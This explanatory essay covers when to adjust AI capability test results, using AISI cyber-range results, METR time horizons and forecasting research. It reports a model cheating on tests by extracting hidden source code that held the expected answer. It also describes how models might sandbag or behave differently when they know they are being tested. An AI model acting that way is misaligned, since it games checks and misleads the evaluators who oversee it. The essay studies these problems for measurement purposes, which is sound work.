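# When judgmental adjustments to measured results are justified in AI risk assessment

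## What it means to adjust a measured result

People often change a number from a test, a trial or a statistical model before they use it. A sales manager, for example, may raise a forecast because she knows of a promotion that the sales history does not reflect. A change like this, based on someone's opinion, is a judgmental adjustment, and the original number is the measured result. Forecasters have studied the practice enough that *Forecasting*, a review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), has a section on it. Evaluators of AI systems also adjust numbers, and these numbers matter because many leading developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide what safeguards their systems need, as Kwa, West and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

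The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one such measurement in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI designed it to resemble a well-protected company's network, gave each model a machine with network access but no login credentials, and asked it to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*; an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

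An assessor estimating risk from a result of "12 out of 12" has reasons to mark it down. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. No human defenders watched the network, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and the fictional company used no cloud services, which is unusual today. The assessor also has reasons to mark the result up. A success rate of 100% cannot rise, but with better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance, the models might have broken into a harder network, or into this one faster. AISI advised reading the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

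Whether any of this should change the figure depends on which quantity the assessor wants to estimate. The chance that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a defended company from the open internet is probably below 100%. The hardest network it could break into, given all possible help, is probably harder than Zero Energy. Each quantity needs its own correction, the true value minus the measured result, and a perfect adjustment would equal that correction. AISI's phrase about the floor indicates the direction of one of these corrections but not its size.

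### Four kinds of adjustment

Assessors have to decide which data count before they have a result to adjust. AISI left out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run. Counting it as a failure would have changed the score from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12, or 92%. The exclusion is easy to defend because the fault was unrelated to the model and was as likely to end a good run as a bad one. Such decisions look worse when an assessor makes them after seeing how they affect the score, and they can change the result more than any later adjustment. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, got estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

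A bias correction is meant to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose the assessor's best guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded 70% of the time with the router set up properly. (This figure and the two that follow are invented.) The bias correction is then minus 30 percentage points.

The same assessor might then advise a company to plan for 85%, because preparing for an attack that fails costs less than being unprepared for one that succeeds. The extra 15 points are a safety margin, deliberately added to the assessor's best guess. Evidence about routers could not show whether the margin is right or wrong, because its justification depends on those costs.

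An override keeps the measured number but sets aside the conclusion that a rule attaches to it. If company policy put every model above 50% in the highest risk class, an assessor would be overriding it by putting this model one class lower because the company has a security team on watch day and night. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did something close to this with the real result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, disputed none of AISI's figures. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he wrote that they do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He had no formal rule to set aside, so he was limiting what readers might conclude from the figures.

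Confusing these acts causes practical harm. A reader who mistakes the 85% for a best estimate may add her own margin to it. Someone who later checks the 85% against events will count the deliberate margin as the assessor's error. Neither can recover the 70% from a report that gives only the final figure.

Adjustments also differ in whether their size is measured or assumed. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The difference between the two success rates would be an estimate of how much the head start helps on this test. An assumed adjustment is a fixed correction or factor that an assessor applies by convention. When METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become in the six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it moved the starting date back by a set interval, in case the company had been using similar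 models internally before release. Nobody can tune a fixed allowance to get a welcome answer in a particular case, but it stays the same size even when the needed correction is zero or ten times larger.

### How a test produces a score

A capability test consists of tasks, each with written instructions and a way of judging the result, usually a program. The evaluator connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. The evaluator also limits how much text the model may process. The model then attempts each task several times, and the score is usually the share of attempts that succeed.

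METR's measured results involve judgment at several points before anyone adjusts them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first work on capability elicitation by trying out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixing failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, check whether it had a large enough budget, and search the records for cheating, with software and by hand. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

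The choice of what to count can affect a result as much as the model's performance does. In AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. The same ten attempts therefore give a score of 30% for complete attacks and 69% for steps.

Chance also adds error. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in twenty. Assessors can reduce this error by doing more runs, but not by applying their opinions about routers or defenders.

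### How a time horizon is computed

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, which is one reason METR's time horizon has become widely quoted. It expresses a model's ability as a task length, measured by how long the task takes a human.

The calculation starts with people. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two successes of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, who reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, report that for 29% of the tasks there was no usable human time, and an expert's value stood in for it. Next, the AI agent attempts the same tasks, and the evaluator reduces each attempt to a success or a failure. Finally, a statistician fits a curve that relates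 the chance of success to the human time. The version in Kwa and colleagues is a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones. It can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task, *t* is the human time for that task, and *β* fixes how steeply the curve falls. The remaining quantity, *h*, is the 50% time horizon: when *t* equals *h*, the fraction comes to one half. Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86. The formula gives it an 80% chance on tasks of 24 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks of ten hours. That is a typical spread, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

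A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

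The shape of the curve is itself an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a more flexible shape from the data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve also can't establish how an agent's risk of failure changes during a long task, because differences between tasks would produce the same pattern. An assessor who extends a time horizon to longer work relies on these assumptions, with little else to rely on at the top of the range. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AISI had the same problem in its cyber tests, where it capped the text that models could process at 2.5 million tokens (word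 fragments). Without the cap, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), success rates would have been too high for a reliable estimate.

### Why a score can differ from the quantity that matters

Weak elicitation pushes scores down. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, and 71% once other researchers had built a better scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. Evaluators can't be sure they have closed it. The gap matters less if the worry is misuse by amateurs, who may get less out of a model than a professional tester does.

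Cheating raises a model's score when the evaluator counts it as success. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting every such attempt as a failure can make the score too low, because the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating.

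Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual worry is that it will make the model look safer than it is. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could happen. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or it may behave well in a test of its conduct and differently after release. A model could also conceivably look less safe than it is, if it takes a test for a game and behaves more recklessly than it would elsewhere.

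Faulty tasks mostly lower scores, because a task that nobody could complete counts as a failure. METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks had ambiguous instructions and others required tools the agent lacked. It called its own check highly biased because it had looked only at failures. A reviewer who never opens the successful runs will not find faults that raised the model's score, such as Zero Energy's router.

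Test tasks also differ from real work, which usually makes scores too high. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or a scarce resource, and models did worse on messier tasks than on others of the same length. The human times used to measure task length add to the problem. On a small set of METR's own software jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon based on newcomers' times may therefore be well under half an hour based on experienced employees' times. Cyber tests often lack an opponent, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends environments with active defenders.

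Critics disagree about how much benchmark results show about real performance. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong for the growth rate, because Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks. But Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecast and real performance is widening. If so, an assessor who reduces every benchmark result by the same percentage will make a larger error each year.

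The adjustment could also be upward here. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. If so, Zero Energy understates what the models could do to an ordinary company.

The same kind of score can reasonably be called a lower bound for one target and an upper bound for another. Barnett and Thiergart call test results lower bounds on everything a model could do with ideal elicitation, while METR has treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on what agents achieve in messy real settings. An adjustment borrowed from one case and applied to the other is likely to move the estimate away from the true value.

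### Two standards for judging an adjustment

The simplest standard for an adjustment is whether it reduces error. An adjustment to a single estimate does so when it moves the estimate towards the true value by less than twice the needed correction. Across many estimates, researchers need an average measure of error. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between estimates and true values, which gives large misses extra weight. Mean absolute percentage error averages the size of each miss as a percentage of the true value. Choosing adjustments by this second measure favours low estimates, which matters for questions of risk. If the true time horizon is four hours, the worst possible underestimate, zero, is an error of 100%, whereas an estimate of twelve hours is an error of 200%.

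Either measure requires knowing the true value. A sales forecaster learns it within weeks, but an AI evaluator may never learn what a model could have done with better elicitation. The best evidence on whether people adjust well therefore comes largely from other fields.

The other standard is whether the adjustment improves the decision. Cutting an estimate from 100% to a more accurate 70% does not improve the decision if every figure above 50% leads to the same safeguards. A safety margin deliberately makes an estimate less accurate, but it can still be justified if underestimating the danger would do much more harm than overestimating it. An assessor who lowers a figure because she considers needless restrictions the more harmful mistake also has to state the harm from each kind of error and show that the adjustment leads to a better decision.

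## The mathematics of when an adjustment helps

Let *c* be the needed correction, the true value minus the measured result, and let *a* be the adjustment that an assessor actually makes. Before the adjustment the estimate is off by *c*, and afterwards it is off by *c* − *a*. The adjustment helps if it makes the squared error smaller:

$$(c-a)^2 < c^2$$

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling leaves

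$$a^2 < 2ac$$

which holds only when *a* has the same sign as *c* and is less than twice as large. Suppose a model succeeds in 100% of test runs and the true figure is 70%, so that *c* is −30 points. Any reduction of less than 60 points then brings the estimate closer to the truth. A reduction of exactly 60 gives 40%, which is as wrong as 100% was.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) compared adjusted and unadjusted sales forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At the three manufacturers among them, 39.5% of adjustments went the right way but not far enough, 28.9% went the right way but too far, and 31.6% went the wrong way. The adjustments that were too small reduced the error by an average of 30% of actual sales, and those that went the wrong way increased it by 29%. Those that went too far reduced it by only 1%, because the ones under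 twice the needed correction reduced the error and the larger ones increased it. Across all three kinds, adjustments reduced the error by an average of about 3% of sales.

### The half-slope condition

An assessor does not know *c* when she adjusts, so the practical question is whether her adjustments reduce error over many cases. Write E[·] for the average over those cases. Without adjustments the mean squared error is E[*c*²]. With them it is

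$$E[(c-a)^2] = E[c^2] - 2E[ac] + E[a^2]$$

so the adjustments lower it only if

$$E[ac] > \tfrac{1}{2}E[a^2]$$

Dividing both sides by E[*a*²] shows that adjusting helps when E[*ac*]/E[*a*²] is more than one half. This ratio is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin in a plot of the needed corrections against the adjustments. A slope of 1 means that when the assessor moved an estimate by ten points, it typically needed to move ten. A slope of one half means that it typically needed to move five, and adjusting then does exactly as much harm as good.

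Adjustments can all be in the right direction and still increase the total squared error, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Suppose ten estimates are each 2 points too low. An assessor corrects nine of them perfectly but raises the tenth by 10 points, leaving it 8 points too high. The total squared error rises from 40 to 64, so the unadjusted results were better overall.

Suppose an assessor has real but modest skill. In this invented example, the needed corrections (*c*) and her adjustments (*a*) both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points, and their correlation is 0.4. E[*c*²] and E[*a*²] are then both 100, and E[*ac*] is 0.4 × 10 × 10 = 40. Because this is less than half of E[*a*²], her adjustments raise the mean squared error from 100 to 100 − 80 + 100 = 120. If she made only half of each adjustment, E[*ac*] would be 20 and E[*a*²] would be 25, and the mean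 squared error would fall to 100 − 40 + 25 = 85.

If both quantities follow a bell curve, this assessor moves the estimate in the right direction 63% of the time. But only 47% of her full adjustments leave it closer to the truth, because many that go in the right direction overshoot. Usually getting the direction right is therefore weak evidence that someone's adjustments help.

Larger adjustments also require more skill. When both means are zero, the correlation must exceed half the ratio of the adjustments' standard deviation to that of the needed corrections. An assessor whose adjustments vary as much as the needed corrections needs a correlation above 0.5, while one whose adjustments vary half as much needs a correlation above 0.25.

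An assumed adjustment requires knowing the average correction needed, but no skill at judging individual cases. If an assessor adds the same amount to every result, the mean squared error falls when that amount has the same sign as the average needed correction and is less than twice as large. For example, if a kind of test understates what models can do by 10 points on average, adding anything between 0 and 20 points to every score will lower the error, and adding 10 will lower it most.

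### Shrinking an adjustment

If an assessor multiplies every proposed adjustment by some number *k*, the mean squared error becomes

$$E[c^2] - 2kE[ac] + k^2E[a^2]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the best multiple:

$$k^* = \frac{E[ac]}{E[a^2]}$$

This is the same slope as before. In the example it is 0.4, and any multiple between 0 and 0.8 is better than not adjusting.

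| Share of the proposed adjustment | Mean squared error | Its square root, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 100 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 (best multiple) | 84 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 (full adjustment) | 120 | 11.0 |

The assessor doesn't need to find the best multiple, since 0.5 does almost as well as 0.4. Even the best multiple only reduces the typical error from 10 points to 9.2, because a correlation of 0.4 explains just 16% of the variation in the needed corrections. *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts* (Harvey, 2005) recommends averaging a person's own forecast with the statistical one, which is the same as making half of the adjustment the person wanted.

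To do better than a rule of thumb, an assessor has to estimate the slope from past cases with known outcomes. Harvey advises forecasters to keep records for this purpose. Franses and de Bruijn (2015), in *Benchmarking judgmentally adjusted forecasts*, estimated something close to the slope for published forecasts of economic growth. They took "the same growth as last time" as the starting estimate and treated the forecasters' departure from it as the adjustment. The estimates were 0.69 for a quarterly Dutch indicator and 0.94 for the International Monetary Fund's yearly forecasts for the United States. Both are above one half, but their standard errors were 0.22 and 0.47, so even 43 quarters or 23 years of data could not rule out a slope below one half.

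A statistical method with the same structure gives an idea of how much data the estimate takes. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small number of carefully labelled examples with a large number of cheap labels from a model, and use the cheap labels to adjust the average of the careful ones. If *Y* is the careful label and *f* the cheap one, and cheap labels are plentiful, the adjustment makes the answer more precise when

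$$\mathrm{Var}(f-Y) < \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

Multiplying this out gives Cov(*f*, *Y*) > ½Var(*f*), which is the half-slope condition. The accuracy required of the model's labels depends on how much the outcomes vary. When half of the outcomes are positive, the model can be wrong up to 25% of the time. When only a tenth are positive, the limit is about 9.5%, although a model that always answered "no" would be wrong only 10% of the time.

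A later version of the method multiplies the adjustment by an estimate of the best *k*. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that estimating *k* uses up some of the gain. With *n* carefully labelled examples and normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between careful and cheap labels exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

For the method to help at all, a correlation of 0.4 therefore requires at least nine labelled examples, and a correlation of 0.1 requires more than 100. Mani and colleagues also found that choosing *k* and measuring the precision on the same examples makes the answer look more precise than it is. They correct this by choosing *k* on one half of the examples and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results, which roughly doubles the number of examples needed. An AI evaluator who wants to shrink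 her own adjustments faces much the same requirement, and she may not have nine past cases in which she learned what a model could really do.

A correction learned from past errors can also go out of date. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns that Theil's method, a standard way of removing systematic errors from people's forecasts, can reduce accuracy when conditions change, because it may correct for biases that no longer apply. The paper suggests giving more weight to recent observations. This seems sensible for AI evaluators, since models and the tests for them change within months, but it leaves them with even fewer cases to learn from.

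### Double counting

Double counting occurs when someone adjusts an estimate for a reason that the estimate already reflects. Suppose an assessor lowers the 100% success rate on Zero Energy to 70% because of the misconfigured router. A colleague then reads about the router and takes off another 30 points. If 70% was right, the total adjustment is twice the needed correction, and the resulting 40% is as far off as the original 100%. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence point out this danger in companies where a forecast passes through several departments, each of which may adjust it for the same reason.

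If an estimate already makes the best use of some piece of information, its remaining error averages zero whatever that information is. An adjustment based only on the same information is then uncorrelated with the needed correction, so E[*ac*] is zero and the mean squared error rises by E[*a*²]. In the earlier example, adjustments with a standard deviation of 10 points would raise it from 100 to 200. Shrinking the adjustments would reduce the increase, but the error is lowest with no adjustment at all.

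Franses and de Bruijn use a stricter definition. They want the expert's contribution to be statistically independent of the model's forecast, since otherwise the expert is adding something the forecast already contains. This seems too strict, because an expert who knows that a model overreacts should make larger changes to its more extreme forecasts. The adjustment should instead be related to the forecast's *error*, which statisticians can test if they have enough past cases. One forecast "encompasses" another when it already contains all the other's useful information, and Petropoulos and colleagues describe tests of encompassing as an alternative to comparing the two forecasts' accuracy.

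Without such data, an assessor can at least ask whether she knows something that the estimate leaves out. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting when the forecaster has significant additional information. It advises against adjusting for a pattern that the statistical model has supposedly missed, because people tend to see patterns in noise. The clearest reason to adjust is a "broken leg", a decisive fact about one case that the model cannot take into account.

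In AI evaluation, double counting is easy to miss because the reasons for adjusting overlap. An assessor might lower a model's time horizon because models do worse on messy tasks, then lower it again because real workplaces keep changing, even though Kwa and colleagues' messiness ratings already account for that. An assessor might also make the mistake in the other direction, by raising a score to allow for better prompting when the evaluator had already spent weeks on the prompts.

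### The safety margin that unequal costs justify

The size of a safety margin depends on how uncertain the assessor is, so the calculation starts from a probability distribution for the true value *X*, after any bias correction. Suppose that underestimating the danger costs *u* for each point of error and that overestimating it costs *o* for each point. The assessor is considering whether to raise the reported figure *r* by one small step. If the true value is above *r*, the step saves *u*. If it is below *r*, the step costs *o*. Raising the figure is worthwhile as long as

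$$u \cdot P(X > r) > o \cdot P(X < r)$$

and the best figure is the one at which the two sides are equal. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, that happens where

$$P(X < r) = \frac{u}{u+o}$$

If underestimating is 19 times as harmful as overestimating, the right-hand side is 19/20 and the assessor should report the 95th percentile. If the two are equally harmful, she should report the median. If needless restrictions were 19 times as harmful as missed dangers, the same formula would give the 5th percentile.

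If a distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, its 95th percentile is about 16 points above the mean. Reporting that percentile instead of the mean raises the mean squared error from 100 to about 371 but cuts the expected loss by about three quarters.

As the evidence improves, the margin should shrink. If better testing halved the standard deviation to 5 points, the right margin would be about 8 points. An assessor who kept the margin at 16 would be acting as if underestimating were about 2,000 times as bad as overestimating.

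For a yes-or-no decision, the ratio instead determines the probability at which to act. If leaving out needed safeguards is 19 times as bad as adding unneeded ones, a company should put safeguards in place when the chance that its model has passed the danger threshold is greater than 5%.

In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser object to how government agencies handle uncertain health risks. They write that if one set of assumptions implies a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another implies 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate. That choice can be correct under the cost rule. If underestimating the risk is 19 times as bad as overestimating it, the higher figure is the better one to report whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. The objection is stronger against an agency that picks the higher figure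 without considering how unlikely it is or how bad each error would be.

*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* (National Academies Press) instead recommends using the mean of all possible risk values, on the grounds that it minimises the social costs of errors. That is correct if overestimates and underestimates of the same size have equal costs, and those costs grow with the square of the error. Using the mean isn't incautious either, since it can be far above the median when a risk has a small chance of being very large.

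Assessors should also correct for bias before they add a margin. *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* (1996) argues that a number chosen with unequal costs in mind is a decision, even if it is called a "forecast". Its method is to correct the number statistically to obtain a forecast, and only then to calculate the best decision. OTexts' *Key principles* makes the same distinction for a manager who wants extra stock because lost sales cost more than storage. The manager should add the extra stock to the supply plan and leave the forecast unchanged.

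### Stacked margins

Risk estimates are often products of several uncertain quantities. An estimate of harm from AI-assisted attacks might multiply the number of people who try, the share who succeed and the damage per success. A cautious assessor may be tempted to use a high value for each. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, analysed how this affects the result.

Suppose the three quantities are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that each logarithm has the same standard deviation *σ*. The 95th percentile of each is 1.645*σ* above its median on the log scale. Multiplying the quantities adds the logarithms, so the cautious product is 3 × 1.645*σ* above the median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × *σ*, because independent errors partly cancel out. The cautious product is therefore

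$$\frac{3 \times 1.645\sigma}{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma} = 2.85$$

standard deviations above the median, which is close to the 99.8th percentile. The same calculation gives the 99th percentile for two quantities.

If each of the three quantities has a 95th percentile ten times its median, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives 1,000 times the median product, whereas the 95th percentile of the product is only about 54 times the median. The larger figure is the product's 99.8th percentile. By the cost rule, an assessor who reports it is acting as though underestimating were about 450 times as bad as overestimating, even if she meant to treat it as 19 times as bad. To reach the 95th percentile of the product, she should set each quantity at about its 83rd percentile. It would be better to use medians or full distributions throughout and add one margin at the end.

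According to Bogen, how much the caution compounds depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. If one input is far more uncertain than the rest, it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the product, and the extra caution is slight. There would be no extra caution if the three quantities always rose and fell together, because setting each at its 95th percentile would then give exactly the 95th percentile of the product. An assessor could reasonably believe that these quantities move together in AI risk, since a more capable model might attract more attackers, help more of them succeed and increase the damage each one does.

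Margins can also stack when several people handle one estimate. An evaluator may report a cautious figure, a safety team may add an allowance to it, and a regulator may set the legal limit lower still. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, two American consultancies argued that the rules for cleaning up polluted sites had a similar mismatch. In their view, the Environmental Protection Agency had decided how much risk it would accept and then issued guidance on methods and exposure factors that distorted its own criteria.

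### One-sided checking

Assessors can bias a result without changing any number, by choosing which results to check. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at a danger threshold, and test noise is equally likely to push the measured score up or down. The measured score then exceeds the threshold in half of all tests. If the developer accepts every result below the threshold, but reruns every test that comes out above it and keeps the second result, the final score exceeds the threshold only when both runs do. The probability of that is ½ × ½ = ¼.

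Each rerun is a fair test, but the procedure as a whole is biased. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer's final score is on average 2 points too low. The rule also makes it more likely that a model clearly above the threshold will be missed. For a model whose true score is one standard deviation above the threshold, the chance of a miss rises from 16% with a single test to 29% under this rule. Averaging the two results is better than keeping the second, but a model exactly at the threshold would still score above it only three eighths of the time.

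The bias can also make a model look more dangerous. An evaluator who suspects weak elicitation might build a better scaffold and retest, but only when the model scores below the threshold. Even if the new scaffold makes no difference, a model whose true capability is exactly at the threshold will end up with a score above it three quarters of the time.

Drug makers face the same temptation when a batch fails a quality test. In *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes companies that repeat a test until the batch passes and then disregard the failures. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. It recommends that companies set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it based on the results. A retest can replace the original result if the laboratory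 finds an error in the original test. If it finds none, the company should report and consider every result.

The FDA's rule does not make the first failure decisive. In one of its examples, a batch with a lower limit of 90% scores 89.5%, and seven retests all give about 99%. The company finds no laboratory error, but after a full investigation it might still conclude that the first result was wrong and release the batch. In another example, the scores are 89%, 90% and 91%. Their average just meets the limit, but the FDA says the retests tend to confirm the original failure.

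Finding an error in a test result differs from rerunning the test, because the error is information about that particular result, while a rerun mostly brings a new draw of the noise. If the record of a run shows that the model copied a hidden answer, the evaluator is right not to count that run as a success, even if they checked only the successes. But a one-sided search still finds only one kind of error, as in METR's review of failed runs. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists a more deliberate version of this among the ways that testing can fail. People dismiss early warnings as false positives, often under a tight deadline, and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, which may include running new tests to support it.

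One-sided checking is a poor safety margin because its size doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other. The rule of rerunning and keeping the second result shifts the average score of a model at the threshold by 0.4 standard deviations, whether the worse error is twice as bad as the other or a hundred times as bad. An assessor who wants a margin can use the cost rule to choose a better one, and state it openly.

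### The values that theory cannot supply

This algebra doesn't show how closely evaluators' adjustments track the corrections that AI tests need, or how large those corrections are on average. In Bova and colleagues' model of dangerous-capability testing, for example, an evaluator runs tests for increasingly severe dangers and reports the highest level at which any test detects something. The model rules out false alarms, so the report can be too low but never too high. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* for each unit of severity, the average shortfall settles at 1/*k*, which is half a unit for a rate of 2 and two units for a rate of 0.5. An evaluator who knew *k* could add 1/*k* to every report and be right on average.

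Her correction would still be wrong if *k* changed. In one of their scenarios the detection rate falls to 0.1 above a certain severity, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, and the shortfall then grows quickly. A correction learned from weaker models would be far too small for the most dangerous ones. Bova and colleagues considered estimating the detection rate from real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but concluded that this would be difficult and that their model's assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

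The cost ratio is even harder to determine. Evidence can help estimate part of it, such as the damage from a cyberattack or the revenue lost to a delayed release. But people also disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the ordinary benefits of a useful product, so two assessors with the same evidence can choose different margins without either making a mistake.

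## Records of adjusted forecasts in business, economics, weather and AI

Sales forecasting has unusually full records of judgmental adjustment, because companies can keep the statistical forecast, the adjusted forecast and the eventual sales for thousands of products. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) drew on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, an international food company, a subsidiary of an American drug maker, and a manufacturer of own-label cleaning products. In each company, software projected future sales from past sales, and staff then met to revise the projections using what they knew about promotions, customers, stocks and the weather.

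Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that staff adjusted 75% of forecasts. That figure fits the manufacturers in the data but not the whole collection. The working paper by Fildes and colleagues gives shares of 61% to 92% at the three manufacturers, 8% and 14% for the retailer's two product groups, and 19% overall, because most of the forecasts came from the retailer. The retailer's four forecasters had to produce more than 26,000 forecasts a week and probably had no time to look at most of them.

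Many of the changes were tiny. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see first, then accept the later ones as they are once they feel they have justified holding the meeting.

### Raising and lowering sales forecasts

At the companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. This average is modest because lowering forecasts greatly reduced the error, but raising them increased it. The table uses figures from Fildes and colleagues, and its last column gives the share of adjustments that moved the forecast away from actual sales.

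| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

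When the manufacturers' staff raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error rose by more than ten points, because a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many small improvements.

Lowering forecasts looks more successful than raising them partly because percentage errors favour low estimates. But the manufacturers' staff also moved forecasts in the wrong direction less often when lowering them (28%) than when raising them (34%), and this measure does not depend on the size of the errors. The staff were therefore better at lowering forecasts than at raising them, though by less than the mean errors suggest.

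Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They also considered whether staff were right about promotions but expected the effect too soon. If so, wrong-sided adjustments should have become rare in the following month. Instead, Fildes and colleagues found that 43% of upward adjustments made right after a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, a higher share than usual.

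If the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, judgment would have improved accuracy by an average of about 9 points across all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin estimate an improvement of over 20 points instead of 3.6, but these two figures do not seem comparable, because the 20 points is the gain on the 3,392 lowered forecasts alone. They thought a ban unrealistic for most companies, and calculated that preventing half of the upward adjustments made in the wrong direction would have gained 7 points.

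Large adjustments did better than small ones. When the manufacturers' staff made a larger than usual change, they chose the right direction 74% of the time for increases and 79% for decreases, compared with 55% and 63% for smaller changes. Small changes are often tweaks or hedges, but Fildes and Goodwin argue that people make a big change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong.

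A company that forbids small adjustments can make its forecasts less accurate. Fildes and colleagues tested such a rule on later data by cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments, and the manufacturers' mean error rose. Many of the small downward adjustments were in the right direction but did not go far enough.

How much an adjustment appears to help also depends on the quality of the starting forecast. The companies' staff had not tuned the software properly, and on the forecasts that the manufacturers later lowered, repeating last month's sales would have given a smaller mean error (41.4%) than the software did (46.9%). Some of the gain from judgment therefore came from repairing a poor baseline, which better software could also have done. An AI evaluator's corrections could look skilful for the same reason if the original test was badly run.

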